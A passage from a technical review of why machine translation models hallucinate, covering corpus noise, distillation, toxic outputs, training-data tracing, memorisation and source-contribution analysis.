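One of the German sentences described an unpleasant situation that the speaker wanted to avoid in future. The model without added noise translated it correctly. The repeated-target model wrote "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". The repeated-source model's output began "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and then repeated itself. The "wheel of history" sentence and the rambling translation about pizzas also came from these experiments, so they don't show what an ordinary translator writes.

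The percentages rest on very few sentences. Eight out of 21 is compatible with a true rate between about 21% and 59%, and two out of 21 with a rate between about 3% and 29%. The repeated-source models were also tested on sources they had seen 1,000 times with wrong targets, so their failures there are not evidence of how they handle other inputs.

The repeated-target model produced its copies for test sources it had never seen. These sources were the same kind of text as the WMT sources in its training data, all of which had wrong targets, so the model may have learned to answer that kind of text with a stock sentence. It still translated ordinary talks almost as well as the clean model, scoring 33.26 BLEU against 33.65. A developer who looked only at this score would probably not notice the problem.

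### When a model's output becomes training data

Developers often train one translation model on the output of another. In sequence-level distillation, a large teacher model translates the source sentences in the corpus, and a smaller student model that needs less computation to run learns from these translations. In back-translation, a model translates ordinary target-language text into the source language to create extra training pairs. Both methods can add a model's hallucinations to the corpus as new noise.

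Raunak and colleagues automatically counted suspected hallucinations to estimate how much noise this creates. They used a multilingual model to find the 1% of pairs whose two sides were least similar in meaning. Among these, they counted a pair as a suspected hallucination if the translation repeated a phrase unusually often or also appeared with another source.

The original 160,000 pairs contained 41 suspected cases. The count rose to 120 when the model without added noise translated the same sources, and to 688 when the repeated-target model was the teacher. With the other three noisy models, it was between 119 and 136. Only 1% of the pairs could qualify, so the maximum was about 1,600. These counts cover errors in the data a student would learn from, but Raunak and colleagues didn't train the students.

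Hallucination may not explain the whole rise from 41 to 120, because a model may also give sources the same translation when they are similar. But the original corpus also contained faulty pairs, such as the German for "and we had no idea where he was" paired with "it looks like the technological problem is solved."

Back-translation tested the repeated-target model on far more than the 21 sentences. Raunak and colleagues had the noisy English–German models translate a million English sentences. Out of a possible 10,000 suspected hallucinations, the repeated-target model produced 7,280, the model with all-different pairs produced 5,009, and the two models with repeated sources produced only 3 and 12.

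Before the similarity filter, the repeated-target model produced 176,184 translations that were shared by different sources, while the model with repeated sources and different targets produced 67. The models sampled tokens according to their probabilities, so whole sentences would recur as often as they did in the first case only if the model assigned them a very high probability. Repeated targets evidently affect many new inputs, even in the direction where the small test found only two copies. The damage from repeated sources seems mostly limited to those sources. There is no back-translation count for the model without added noise, so we can't tell how many cases would have occurred anyway.

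Dankers and Raunak did train the students, on much larger corpora of 12 to 48 million pairs in five translation directions. They compared each student with a baseline of the same size trained on the original pairs. The students produced 31% more oscillatory hallucinations on average, although the increase varied a lot and did not occur from Polish to English. They also produced 13.8% more detached hallucinations, which Dankers and Raunak identified as poor translations that recurred at least five times.

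Distillation also reduced some errors. The students had fewer of the recurring detached hallucinations than their teachers. On the worst training pairs, they scored higher than both the teachers and the baselines on an automatic measure of translation quality. A teacher seldom reproduces the target of a badly mismatched pair, so training the student on the teacher's translations removes some of the noise. For the Pikauba line, the teacher's and student's translations were at least about Pikauba.

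Part of the increase in oscillation also came from the teachers' greedy decoding. When the teachers used a wider beam search instead, the students' oscillation rate fell below the baseline's.

Dankers and Raunak then tried to repair the teachers by training each one for another 200 steps on 500,000 pairs where its translation was confident and nearly matched the target. This cut oscillatory hallucinations by 55% in the teachers and 59% in their students, while the same amount of training on randomly chosen pairs increased them slightly. The choice of pairs matters, but this selection favours pairs that the teacher already translates well, so it may leave out difficult pairs as well as faulty ones.

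### Ordinary corpora and partial copies

Exact copies are much less common when nobody adds noise. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* studied a German–English model trained on about two thirds of a 5.8-million-pair corpus. Professional translators checked 3,415 outputs that various detectors had picked out, and marked 118 as fully detached from their sources. Many of the 118 were repeats, and only 4 of the 44 different texts among them were exact copies of training targets.

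The others did contain long passages that were frequent in the training data. One German sentence about moving into a room and admiring the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Another, about expensive bus and underground tickets in Stockholm, became a sentence about a centrally located hotel. Both outputs sound like text from hotel reviews or booking sites.

This weakens the case that mismatched pairs supply whole sentences, but they could still play a role. A model might learn from mismatched travel pages that almost any travel sentence can follow a travel source, then build a new sentence from familiar parts. Correct pairs could have the same effect by making hotel phrases common, in which case fallback alone would be enough to explain the invented sentence. We can't tell from the number of exact copies which explanation is right.

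### Insults in Tamil

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* looked for hallucinations in M2M-100, a family of three models that translate between 100 languages. The models have 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters and were trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs collected from the web. The study also tested SMaLL100, a small model distilled from the largest one.

The toxic hallucinations are the most suggestive evidence. More than one in eight of the hallucinations in Tamil contained words on a list of insults, obscenities and similar terms. The toxic outputs shared many words, and the same ones appeared for unrelated sources and in different models. Larger models didn't necessarily produce fewer toxic hallucinations. SMaLL100 repeated some of its teacher's word for word.

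The researchers infer from this repetition that the toxic text probably came from the training data. In a footnote, they report that they inspected the Common Crawl web collections used to build that data and found translations that exactly matched the toxic hallucinations. They don't say how many outputs they matched or which source sentences those translations were paired with. An insult could be a correct translation of another insult, so the match shows where the words probably came from but not that the pairs were faulty.

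The source of SMaLL100's copying is unclear for a similar reason. It learned from 456 million of the original M2M pairs, so it may have learned some of the toxic sentences from that data as well as from its teacher.

Corpus noise might matter most for languages with little training data. In the other results, the three M2M models hallucinated in an average of 11% to 15% of translations between English and these languages, compared with 0.025% or less for languages with plenty of data. A few languages account for much of the higher average, since the largest model's median rate was only about 2%.

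Detached hallucinations were more common for languages with little data. Oscillatory ones dominated for languages with moderate or large amounts, and made up almost all the hallucinations in translations from those languages into English. Raunak and colleagues' experiment suggests repeated sources in the corpus as a possible cause of the oscillatory hallucinations, but the study didn't check for them, and there can be other causes.

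Models also hallucinated more when translating out of English. More than 90% of the off-target hallucinations (those in the wrong language) occurred in this direction. Training pairs with a target in the wrong language could teach this error, but the study again didn't check for them.

Unfamiliar subject matter seems to have played little part, unlike with the medical translator that Müller and colleagues tested outside its field. The M2M models didn't hallucinate consistently more on medical text about COVID-19 than on sentences from Wikipedia, and the researchers suggest that the huge web corpus already covered most subjects. The models lacked good data for particular languages, and each bad pair has more weight in a small corpus.

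Another test was to pass a source that had caused a hallucination to a different model. Other M2M models corrected detached hallucinations less often than oscillatory ones. NLLB, a model from outside the family, was much better at improving the hallucinated translations, especially for languages with little data. We would expect this if the M2M models' shared corpus caused the detached errors. But those models also share a design, and NLLB was a stronger translator overall, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

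ChatGPT, which the researchers tested in March 2023, made different mistakes. When they added small errors to English sentences, it sometimes wrote in the wrong language or added extra text. In one case it answered in Vietnamese that the sentence was in English and so couldn't be translated. This reply looks more like something from a chatbot than a sentence from a translation corpus.

### Taking the faulty examples out

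If faulty pairs cause an error, removing them and retraining should reduce it. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) tested this for toxic language in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*. They trained separate systems to translate English into eight languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese as two. They used word lists to count the toxic terms on each side of every training pair, and their main filter removed all pairs where the counts differed.

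| Translation from English into | Toxic outputs without filtering | Toxic outputs after removing unbalanced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| French | 7,168 | 966 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 70 |
| Spanish | 2,320 | 247 |
| Catalan | 1,910 | 360 |
| Basque | 1,167 | 129 |
| Western Persian | 700 | 80 |
| Simplified Chinese | 101 | 1 |
| Traditional Chinese | 17 | 0 |

The total number of toxic outputs fell by 89%, while translation quality hardly changed in most languages. With a milder filter, which removed only pairs where the difference was greater than one, toxic outputs fell by about half in Spanish but rose from 1,167 to 1,373 in Basque. This makes sense if the usual fault is a single unmatched insult, since the milder filter keeps those pairs.

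The experiment is good evidence that training pairs cause toxic additions, but mismatch may not be the whole reason. Word lists miss many terms, so a correctly translated insult can look unbalanced when one language's list lacks the word. The filter would then remove that correct pair too, and the model would see fewer toxic words overall.

In the main study, which used a large multilingual model, Costa-jussà and colleagues found that 45.6% of the added toxic words had a source contribution above 40%, which they took as a sign of mistranslation rather than hallucination. For example, the model translated "gangly" into Catalan as an insult. But when it translated "I love being chubby" into French, it added a vulgar word that matched nothing in the English.

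Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, had more control over the content of the errors because they planted them. They used XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. Where both the article and the summary mentioned England, they changed it to China in about half of the summaries. For example, one article reported that England's women had reached a World Cup quarter-final, but its altered summary named China instead. They changed 2,383 summaries in this way, 1.2% of the data, and made similar swaps for Wales, Australia and London.

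A model trained on the altered data would make these particular substitutions, while one trained on the original data would not. The difficulty was finding the examples responsible. Standard methods for estimating the influence of each training example did worse at this than an ordinary word search. Ladhak and colleagues therefore took some of the model's errors, had people correct them, and made two copies of the model. They trained one copy briefly on the corrected outputs and the other on the errors. They then scored every training example:

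score(x, y) = ℓ(x, y; θ_correct) − ℓ(x, y; θ_error)

Here x is the article, y is its training summary, ℓ is the loss, and θ_correct and θ_error are the parameters of the two copies. A high score means the copy with the error predicts the training summary better than the corrected copy does. If correcting "China" to "England" makes a training summary much harder to predict, that summary probably contributed to the error. The full method, which also trained a classifier on the highest and lowest scores, found the planted examples with a mean average precision of 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

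The method also worked on errors that nobody had planted. Ladhak and colleagues used it on a summariser that was trained on *New York Times* articles and sometimes named people who weren't in the article it was summarising. Removing the training examples the method identified and retraining cut these inventions by 70%, compared with 20% for the best existing method. In a second task, writing restaurant descriptions from structured data, the method cut errors of meaning by 55%. The remaining errors could come from faulty examples the method missed or from another cause, such as the decoder's prior.

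### Tracing an invention through trillions of words

Retraining is expensive, so researchers have also looked for ways to trace the output of large language models directly to their training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a response with all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training data. It works for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their data. The tool uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so it can find the longest match for each part of a response without reading the whole corpus. A typical search takes about 4.5 seconds.

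Many of these matches are ordinary phrases. To find the more unusual ones, the tool gives each matching passage a score:

score = f(w₁) × f(w₂) × … × f(wₙ)

In this formula, f(w) is the frequency of a token in the training data. The score is the probability that a generator drawing tokens independently would produce the passage. The tool keeps the passages with the lowest scores, which tend to be long or contain rare words, and displays at most ten documents for each.

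*Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) reports that OLMo 2 13B wrongly gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although the main part of its training data ended in December 2022. A tool for searching the training data found the August date in examples from a later stage of training, which teach the model how to respond to users. The date may have been correct for another model, but these examples apparently taught it to OLMo 2 13B. The developers removed statements about knowledge cutoffs from that stage when they trained the 32B version.

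A match like this can suggest a source for the output, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents the tool finds as causes. The model may have learned a phrase from thousands of similar sentences, or from a paraphrase that an exact search can't find.

*DataDignity* (2026) tests tracing methods on cases where the relevant documents are known. The study further trained language models on a special corpus and asked questions about it. It also included decoy documents on the same topic that lacked the facts needed for the answer. A method that relies on shared words or topics can easily choose a decoy. When questions were reworded with tricks such as role-play or added noise, a ranking model trained for the task put the right documents in its top ten an average of 13.2 percentage points more often than the best search method.

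These questions have answers that a document supports. An invented translation is harder to trace, because the training pair the model learned it from may have nothing in common with the user's sentence.

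## Memorised training examples and the errors they set off

A translation model can translate a sentence well and then fail completely when someone adds a single word to it. The memorisation account explains why this happens to some sentences and not others, which neither a fallback to common phrases nor a faulty training pair does. On this account, the model can translate those sentences only because it trained on them, and it has no general rule to use when the extra word makes a sentence differ from the training example.

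### Why accurate models memorise

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a classifier often can't reach the best possible accuracy without memorising training examples, even though the purpose of training is to learn patterns that work on new inputs.

Most categories contain many kinds of example. Photographs of birds, for instance, show different species in close-up, among leaves or in the sky. A few of these kinds are common but many are rare, so a training set usually contains many kinds that appear only once. The model often can't infer the right label for such an example from the rest of the data, so it has to memorise the example.

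Memorising the label of a one-off example helps only if its kind turns up again when people use the model. In a training set of n examples, a kind with a frequency of about 1/n has a good chance of doing so, but a far rarer kind does not. Feldman points out that you can't tell from a single example how rare its kind is. A model that ignores all its one-off examples loses accuracy on the useful ones, so the best policy is to memorise them all. This includes examples with wrong labels, as long as the label in the data is still the most likely one given everything else the model has learned.

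The theorem puts a price on each one-off example that the model gets wrong:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off training examples the model gets wrong)

The value of τ depends only on the size of the training set and the spread of the frequencies. For 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds that follow Zipf's law (the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on), τ is at least 0.47/50,000. About 8,500 of the examples (17%) are each the only one of their kind, so getting them all wrong would raise the error rate by about 8 percentage points. Feldman estimates that not fitting such examples well adds about 7 points to an unavoidable error rate of about 15%.

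The theorem is about predicting labels, not generating sentences as translation models do. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such proofs apply to typical datasets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) points out that Raunak and colleagues used the theory to explain hallucinations without testing whether it holds for translation.

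### The memorisation value

Feldman measures memorisation by comparing models trained with and without a given example:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S without example i]

Here A is the training procedure, S is the training set, h is the trained model, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and label of example i. These are probabilities because training involves chance. A value near 1 means the model gets the example right only if it trained on that example. Feldman suggests a cut-off such as 0.5 for calling a label memorised.

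Retraining a translator 160,000 times, leaving out a different pair each time, is impractical, so Raunak and colleagues trained ten models, each on a random subset of about 101,000 of their 160,000 German–English pairs. Each pair was missing from about 37% of these subsets, so on average six models had trained on it and four hadn't. All ten models translated the source, and the researchers scored each translation by its similarity to the training target. The memorisation value is the average score of the models that had trained on the pair minus the average of those that hadn't. If these averages were 0.95 and 0.25, the value would be 0.70. The researchers dropped any pair that was missing from fewer than two subsets.

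The German "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", paired with the translation "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", had one of the highest memorisation values, 0.94. A model is unlikely to learn to choose "gobble" from anything else in a collection of talks. In another highly memorised pair, at 0.82, the translation left out the label identifying the speaker as a woman.

A value near zero can mean that the model always gets the example right or never does. The mismatched pair in which "and we had no idea where he was" became a sentence about a technological problem scored only 0.08, presumably because the models kept translating the German correctly. A pair that occurs a thousand times would also score close to zero, because removing one copy leaves 999. The exact copies that Raunak and colleagues produced with repeated targets therefore do not count as memorisation in this sense.

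In *Memorisation Cartography*, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) estimated the values for a million examples in each of five language pairs, using 40 models that each trained on a random half of the data. They replaced the similarity score with the average probability that the models assigned to the target's tokens. The estimates were stable, with a correlation of 0.94 between values from the first 20 models and values from the other 20.

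The noisiest pairs were hard to memorise. One matched "She's not a child anymore" with a German sentence meaning "You spoiled the child, Matthew". The models gave such targets a low probability even after 100 passes through the data. High memorisation values were more common among pairs with a subtle fault, such as a French translation of "Kenneth, what are you doing here?" that omits the name. Memorisation and corpus noise overlap less than one might expect, at least when each faulty pair occurs only once.

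### Breaking a sentence with one extra word

According to the explainer *Hallucination*, Agarwal and colleagues drew the tokens for their one-token insertion test from four groups: common, rare, mid-frequency and punctuation. They inserted each token at the beginning, at the end, just before the last token or at a random place in the middle. They compared translations using a modified BLEU score that counts shared words and shared pairs of adjacent words. They tested only sentences whose ordinary translation scored above 0.09 against the reference, and they counted a hallucination when the translations before and after the insertion scored below 0.01 against each other.

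A small transformer was less fragile than the older recurrent translators, but still hallucinated about 15% of the time. Adding a perturbed copy of every sentence to the training data was the best remedy, but it protected the model mainly against the kinds of token and the positions used in those perturbations. Agarwal and colleagues didn't establish why some sentences triggered hallucinations.

Raunak and colleagues proposed that memorisation causes these errors. They took the 100 training sentences with the highest memorisation values and 100 random sentences from the rest. They drew 30 tokens at random from the 100 most common in the corpus and inserted each one at the start of every sentence. They repeated the comparison using three similarity measures to calculate the memorisation value, including chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters.

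| Measure behind the memorisation value | Memorised sentences that hallucinated, out of 100 | Random sentences that hallucinated, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 | 1 |
| BLEU | 42 | 2 |
| Exact match | 8 | 4 |

The 51 sentences in the first row produced 431 hallucinations, so on average each hallucinated with eight or nine of the 30 tokens. The single random sentence did so with only one. The difference between eight and four could easily be chance. Exact match is a crude measure for whole sentences because a translation that differs from the target by one word scores the same as nonsense, so it probably identifies memorised sentences less reliably.

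Part of this result follows from the definition of memorisation. A high memorisation value means that models trained without the pair translate the sentence badly. Adding a word makes it a sentence the model hasn't trained on, so the model may translate it about as badly as one trained without the pair. But this explains poor translations better than completely unrelated ones. The memorised sentences were also odd, with many repeated words and numbers, and small changes might disrupt the translation of odd sentences whether or not a model has memorised them.

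Dankers and colleagues tested whether oddness alone could make the sentences fragile. They inserted more than 300 different tokens at four positions in 1,000 English sentences and had models translate the results into Dutch. When the models had trained on the original sentences, the ones whose translations failed after an insertion tended to have high memorisation values. This link disappeared when the models had trained on other data, though it should have appeared in both groups if oddness alone were the cause. The result supports the memorisation account, but the comparison is imperfect because the two groups of models also had different training corpora.

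The study also offers some evidence that Feldman's theory holds for translation. Dankers and colleagues removed groups of examples from the training data and retrained the model, and quality generally fell most when the removed examples had high memorisation values. Models trained without those examples also tended to hallucinate more often. Deleting memorised sentences is therefore a poor remedy. Although they are fragile themselves, they help the model translate other sentences.

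### What comes out when a sentence breaks

These experiments identify which inputs are mistranslated when perturbed, but Raunak and colleagues didn't compare the resulting translations with the training text. A perturbed sentence could trigger another memorised translation, but it could equally cause the decoder to produce its default output. Some of the outputs that Agarwal and colleagues collected were repetitive loops or text still largely in the source language, which don't look like recalled translations.

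Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, looked for memorised text in a translation model's output. They trained an English–German model on 48 million pairs and gave it only the beginning of each training source, at most 75% of the words. If the model still produced the complete training translation word for word, they counted the pair as memorised. This happened for 174 of 100,000 pairs that occurred once in the data and for 317 of 100,000 that occurred twice.

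One memorised source was "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses". Its German translation in the training data means only "Why study in Peru?". When Raunak and Menezes changed the ending to "University Courses" or "Summer Courses", the model gave the same translation, leaving out the courses. When they changed the beginning to "You study in Peru?", it translated the whole line.

To see how common this was, they used a language model to replace one word at a time with another that fitted the context. The translation model still produced the memorised translation 52% of the time after a change near the end of the source, but only 8% of the time after a change to the first word. They suggest that the opening words trigger the memorised translation. The pattern was weaker from Russian into English, where pairs that occurred once kept the memorised translation in 49% of cases even after a change to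 the first word.

Memorisation can therefore cause two opposite errors. In the earlier experiment, a small change made a good translation collapse, while here the translation stays the same when it should change.

The two studies also got different results from adding something to the start of a source text. Raunak and Menezes put an exclamation mark in front of the 520 sources they had identified as memorised, and got a new translation for 339 of them. An automatic quality score for these 339 rose from 55 to 84. In the earlier study, adding a word at the start had led to hallucinations.

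Several differences could account for this. The later model had about 300 times as much training data, so it was more likely to be able to translate the sentence another way. Its memorised translations were often poor, whereas the earlier test required an acceptable translation to begin with. Raunak and Menezes also tried five symbols and reported the best. They counted only outputs that began with the exclamation mark, which would exclude many hallucinations. Their result shows that losing a memorised translation doesn't always make a model hallucinate.

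### Recall and prior

A model that reproduces a training translation from only part of its source may be guessing rather than recalling that particular example. Dankers and Raunak cut the words for football from a Polish phrase for Trinidad and Tobago's national team, and their model still wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". The output matches the training translation, but football is also a good guess for any national team.

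In another of their examples, a student model was given only "Electrical industry in Dominican". It wrote the German for "Electrical industry in Dominican Republic" and added "AmarillasLatinas.net", a web address from the missing part of the source. This looks more like recall, because few sentences about industry end with that address. But if the corpus contains many headings from that website, the address could be a common ending for headings of this type.

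A prior makes text probable if the text or its parts are frequent in the training data. Recall depends on a link between one input and one output, so it can return a sentence that occurred only once. A sentence that occurs once in 48 million training targets is almost certainly not the decoder's general default, unless its wording is so ordinary that the decoder would compose it anyway.

Language models also memorise training examples. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the opening of a training passage and checked whether they continued it exactly for 50 tokens. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, did so for at least 1% of its training data. Exact continuations were more common with larger models, more frequently repeated passages and longer openings. In a sample with many repeated passages, GPT-J continued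 33% of passages exactly when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450.

Carlini and colleagues also gave the passages to GPT-2, an older model family trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 continued 6% of them exactly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, which a model can predict without recalling a particular document. Most of the 40% therefore depended on the training data, although comparing two model families doesn't show which passages did.

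Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation passage by passage, using a second model as a reference for what is generally predictable:

memorised bits = log₂ p(passage | trained model) − log₂ p(passage | reference model)

Researchers can measure how much a trained model has memorised a passage by taking the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives it and subtracting the same logarithm for a reference model. They count negative results as zero. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻²⁰, the trained model holds 40 bits of information about that passage beyond general patterns. A common phrase scores close to zero because both models give it a high probability.

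Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the set-up, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and got about 0.8. Even at 3.6 bits, a model with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens could store only 0.002 bits per token, which is enough to memorise a small selection of its training text but not the typical sentence.

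When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text without duplicates, the share of training passages that the models completed exactly fell as the dataset grew, until it was almost equal to the share for unseen passages. By then, general patterns explained essentially all the exact completions. This is compatible with the earlier results, because real corpora contain many duplicates and Carlini and colleagues found that repetition greatly increases recall.

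*Memory Dial* (2026) trained otherwise identical models while varying a setting that encourages memorisation. As the setting increased, the models went from giving generic, uncertain outputs for their training examples to recalling those examples exactly. Their outputs for new examples stayed much the same. This suggests that a model falls back on generic text when it has no usable memory of an example, as the fallback explanation would predict for a memorised sentence after a disturbance.

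### A test that separates them

*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) still calls telling memorisation from generalisation an important research problem. Feldman's comparison is the most direct approach, but it requires retraining. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a cheaper test that uses only the finished model. By Bayes' rule, a continuation s can be probable after an opening p because its prior is high, meaning that it is common everywhere, or because it belongs with this particular opening. Their example of the former is "The murder was committed by John Doe", where the name is a common placeholder. To separate the two cases, they calculate

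ratio = P(s | p) / average of P(s | q) over many random openings q

Suppose a model assigns a continuation a probability of 0.8 after its own opening. If the probability averages 0.2 after random openings, the ratio of the two is 4 and the text is simply common. If it averages one in a billion, the ratio is 800 million, which suggests the model is recalling the text.

Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio on 50 passages from Wikipedia by retraining a small model without each one. The ratio correlated with the memorisation value at 0.71. They then applied the test to large OPT and Llama models and found that between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have classified as memorised were common text. In another dataset, where every sequence occurred only once in the training data, about 40% were still common, so a single occurrence is weak evidence that a model recalled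 the sequence. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes how models can piece together a passage from near-duplicates, which a count of exact matches would miss.

A high ratio can have causes other than recall. A model that can do arithmetic will give the right answer a high probability after the question and a tiny one after random text, even if it has never trained on that sum. This matters less for a detached hallucination, because a model can't work out unrelated text from the source. But a model can have a default output for a particular topic. The hotel sentences that translation models invent for travel sources would be improbable after a legal source, so the random inputs should include some on the same subject as the source.

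For an invented translation, the predictions would be as follows.

| Check | If the model recalled a training example | If the text came from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model other sources on the same subject | The invented sentence becomes very improbable | It stays fairly probable |
| Retrain without the matching training pair | The sentence disappears | The sentence still appears |

Raunak and colleagues' ten models would allow a version of the second check without further training. For each hallucination, a researcher could find the training pair with the most similar target and compare the models that trained on that pair with those that didn't. This pair may not be the one that supplied the perturbed source, so a model can produce text it never memorised even when the sentence that was perturbed has a high memorisation value.

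## Does a hallucinating translator ignore its source?

If a decoder without usable input falls back on what it usually writes, the source should contribute little to the words of a hallucination. Researchers have tested this by estimating the relative contributions of the source and the text already written to each word. Several studies found that the source's share drops when a translator hallucinates, but one direct comparison found that it rises slightly.

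Earlier studies examined attention weights. At each step, the decoder gives every source token a weight and takes the weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, cite hallucinations in which almost all the weight went to punctuation and the token that marks the end of the source, which carry little meaning.

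However heavily the decoder weights these final tokens, they often add almost nothing, because their vectors are close to zero. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) found that the more weight the end token had, the more of the decoder's information came from the text already written. The decoder seems to skip the source by attending to this token, and it also does this in good translations, for example when completing a word.

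### Dividing a prediction into shares

Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method first developed for image classifiers, tries to measure contributions directly. It starts with the score of the predicted token before softmax. It then passes this score backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input tokens. The amount at each neuron is called its relevance, and a conservation rule keeps the total the same in every layer:

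score = sum of relevances in the last layer = … = sum of relevances in the first layer

Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it. Voita and colleagues did this in proportion to their positive contributions:

relevance passed from j to i = relevance of j × (positive contribution of i to j) / (sum of all positive contributions to j)

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 0.4 and received contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from three others. It passes back 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.4.

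In a translator, part of the relevance crosses from each decoder layer to the encoder, and the method follows it down to the source tokens. The rest ends up on the tokens already written, known as the target prefix. Rescaling the total to 1 gives two shares for each prediction:

source contribution + target contribution = 1

If three source tokens receive 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and two prefix tokens receive 0.2 and 0.1, the source contribution is 0.7. For the first word, the source contribution is always 1 because there is no prefix yet.

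These shares depend partly on how they are calculated. Voita and colleagues left out negative contributions because the patterns looked unreasonable when they included them. The source's share can also fall because the prefix contributes more, even if the source contributes as much as before.

### What a wrong beginning does

Voita and colleagues trained an English–French model on a million sentence pairs and averaged the shares over 1,000 test pairs of equal length. The source's share fell gradually as the translation got longer, presumably because the decoder had more of its own text to stay consistent with.

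They then replaced the prefixes with the beginnings of unrelated French sentences. The source contribution dropped sharply at every position, even when the prefix was a single random token. The remaining contribution was spread over many source tokens.

Voita and colleagues compared models trained on between one million and 30 million sentence pairs. Those trained on more data generally relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer of its tokens. This would help explain why the M2M models hallucinated most in languages with little data, although the experiment varied the size of one corpus and not the language.

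The random prefixes only imitate hallucination, since the model didn't write them. Halfway through an unrelated sentence, there may be no next word that is both grammatical and a translation of the source, so a low source contribution could be reasonable. The experiment shows that a wrong beginning weakens the source's influence, but it can't explain why a translator would begin wrongly.

### Exposure bias

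A decoder might rely too much on its prefix partly because of how it is trained. In standard training, the prefix always comes from the correct translation, even where the model would have chosen a different word. When the model translates a new sentence, the prefix is its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A model trained only on correct prefixes may rely just as much on a wrong one, so that one mistake leads to more.

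Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this with minimum risk training, which uses the model's own translations. For each source x with correct translation y, the model generates several candidates ỹ, and training reduces their expected error:

risk = sum over the candidates of P(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

Here Δ is 1 minus a BLEU score, so it is large when a candidate shares little with the correct translation. Wang and Sennrich first trained German–English models on medical text in the standard way, then continued with minimum risk training using four candidates per source. They tested the models on the same unfamiliar fields that Müller and colleagues had used. Two German speakers judged the translations.

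The table gives the share of hallucinations on the unfamiliar texts. Beam size is the number of partial translations the decoder keeps, and label smoothing is a training method that discourages overconfidence.

| Training | Beam size 1 | Beam size 4 | Beam size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Standard, then minimum risk | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Standard with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
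| Standard with label smoothing, then minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% |

At a beam size of 4, the usual setting, minimum risk training reduced hallucinations by about a fifth. On medical text, the standard models hallucinated in only 1–2% of translations. One standard model translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it", while the retrained one wrote "We have found it". But most hallucinations remained, so exposure bias can only partly explain them. Minimum risk training also directly rewards overlap with the correct translation, which might reduce hallucinations in other ways.

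To see why a wrong beginning persists, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities the standard model gave to correct translations with those it gave to random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translations were clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, once the earlier words of a random sentence were in place, the model gave its next word about the same probability as the next word of the correct translation. Minimum risk training widened the gap between correct translations and random sentences.

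This also explains why a wider search made hallucinations more common. Suppose each word of a correct ten-word translation has a probability of 0.3. An invented sentence of the same length starts with a word of probability 0.03, but each of its other nine words has a probability of 0.4. The correct translation has a total probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, and the invented sentence has 0.03 × 0.4⁹, or about 7.9 × 10⁻⁶. Greedy decoding rejects the invented sentence at its first word, while a wide beam keeps it and eventually selects it as the more probable of the two. Beam search had reduced hallucinations in Agarwal and colleagues' test, but those models could already translate the undisturbed sentences.

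Voita and colleagues measured the source contribution in models trained both ways and found that minimum risk training raised it. When they supplied random prefixes, the retrained model kept more of the source's influence than any other they tested. A simpler remedy, replacing 10% of the prefix tokens with random ones during training, also raised the source contribution. This makes sense if the model learns to rely less on the prefix when it is less reliable.

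### The contrary result

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, tested the prediction on text that a model had actually generated. They distinguished three hypotheses about the source during a hallucination:

- Under the low source contribution hypothesis, the source as a whole contributes less than usual.
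- Under the local hypothesis, a small number of source tokens supply most of the source's contribution.
- Under the static hypothesis, the pattern of contributions across the source tokens barely changes from one output word to the next.

They took 50,000 English sentences from the training data of an English–Chinese model and altered them with misspellings, capital letters or an extra token at the start. They kept the cases where the model translated the original acceptably but produced an almost completely different translation of the altered version. This gave 2,200 pairs: 623 from misspellings, 270 from capitals and 1,307 from extra tokens.

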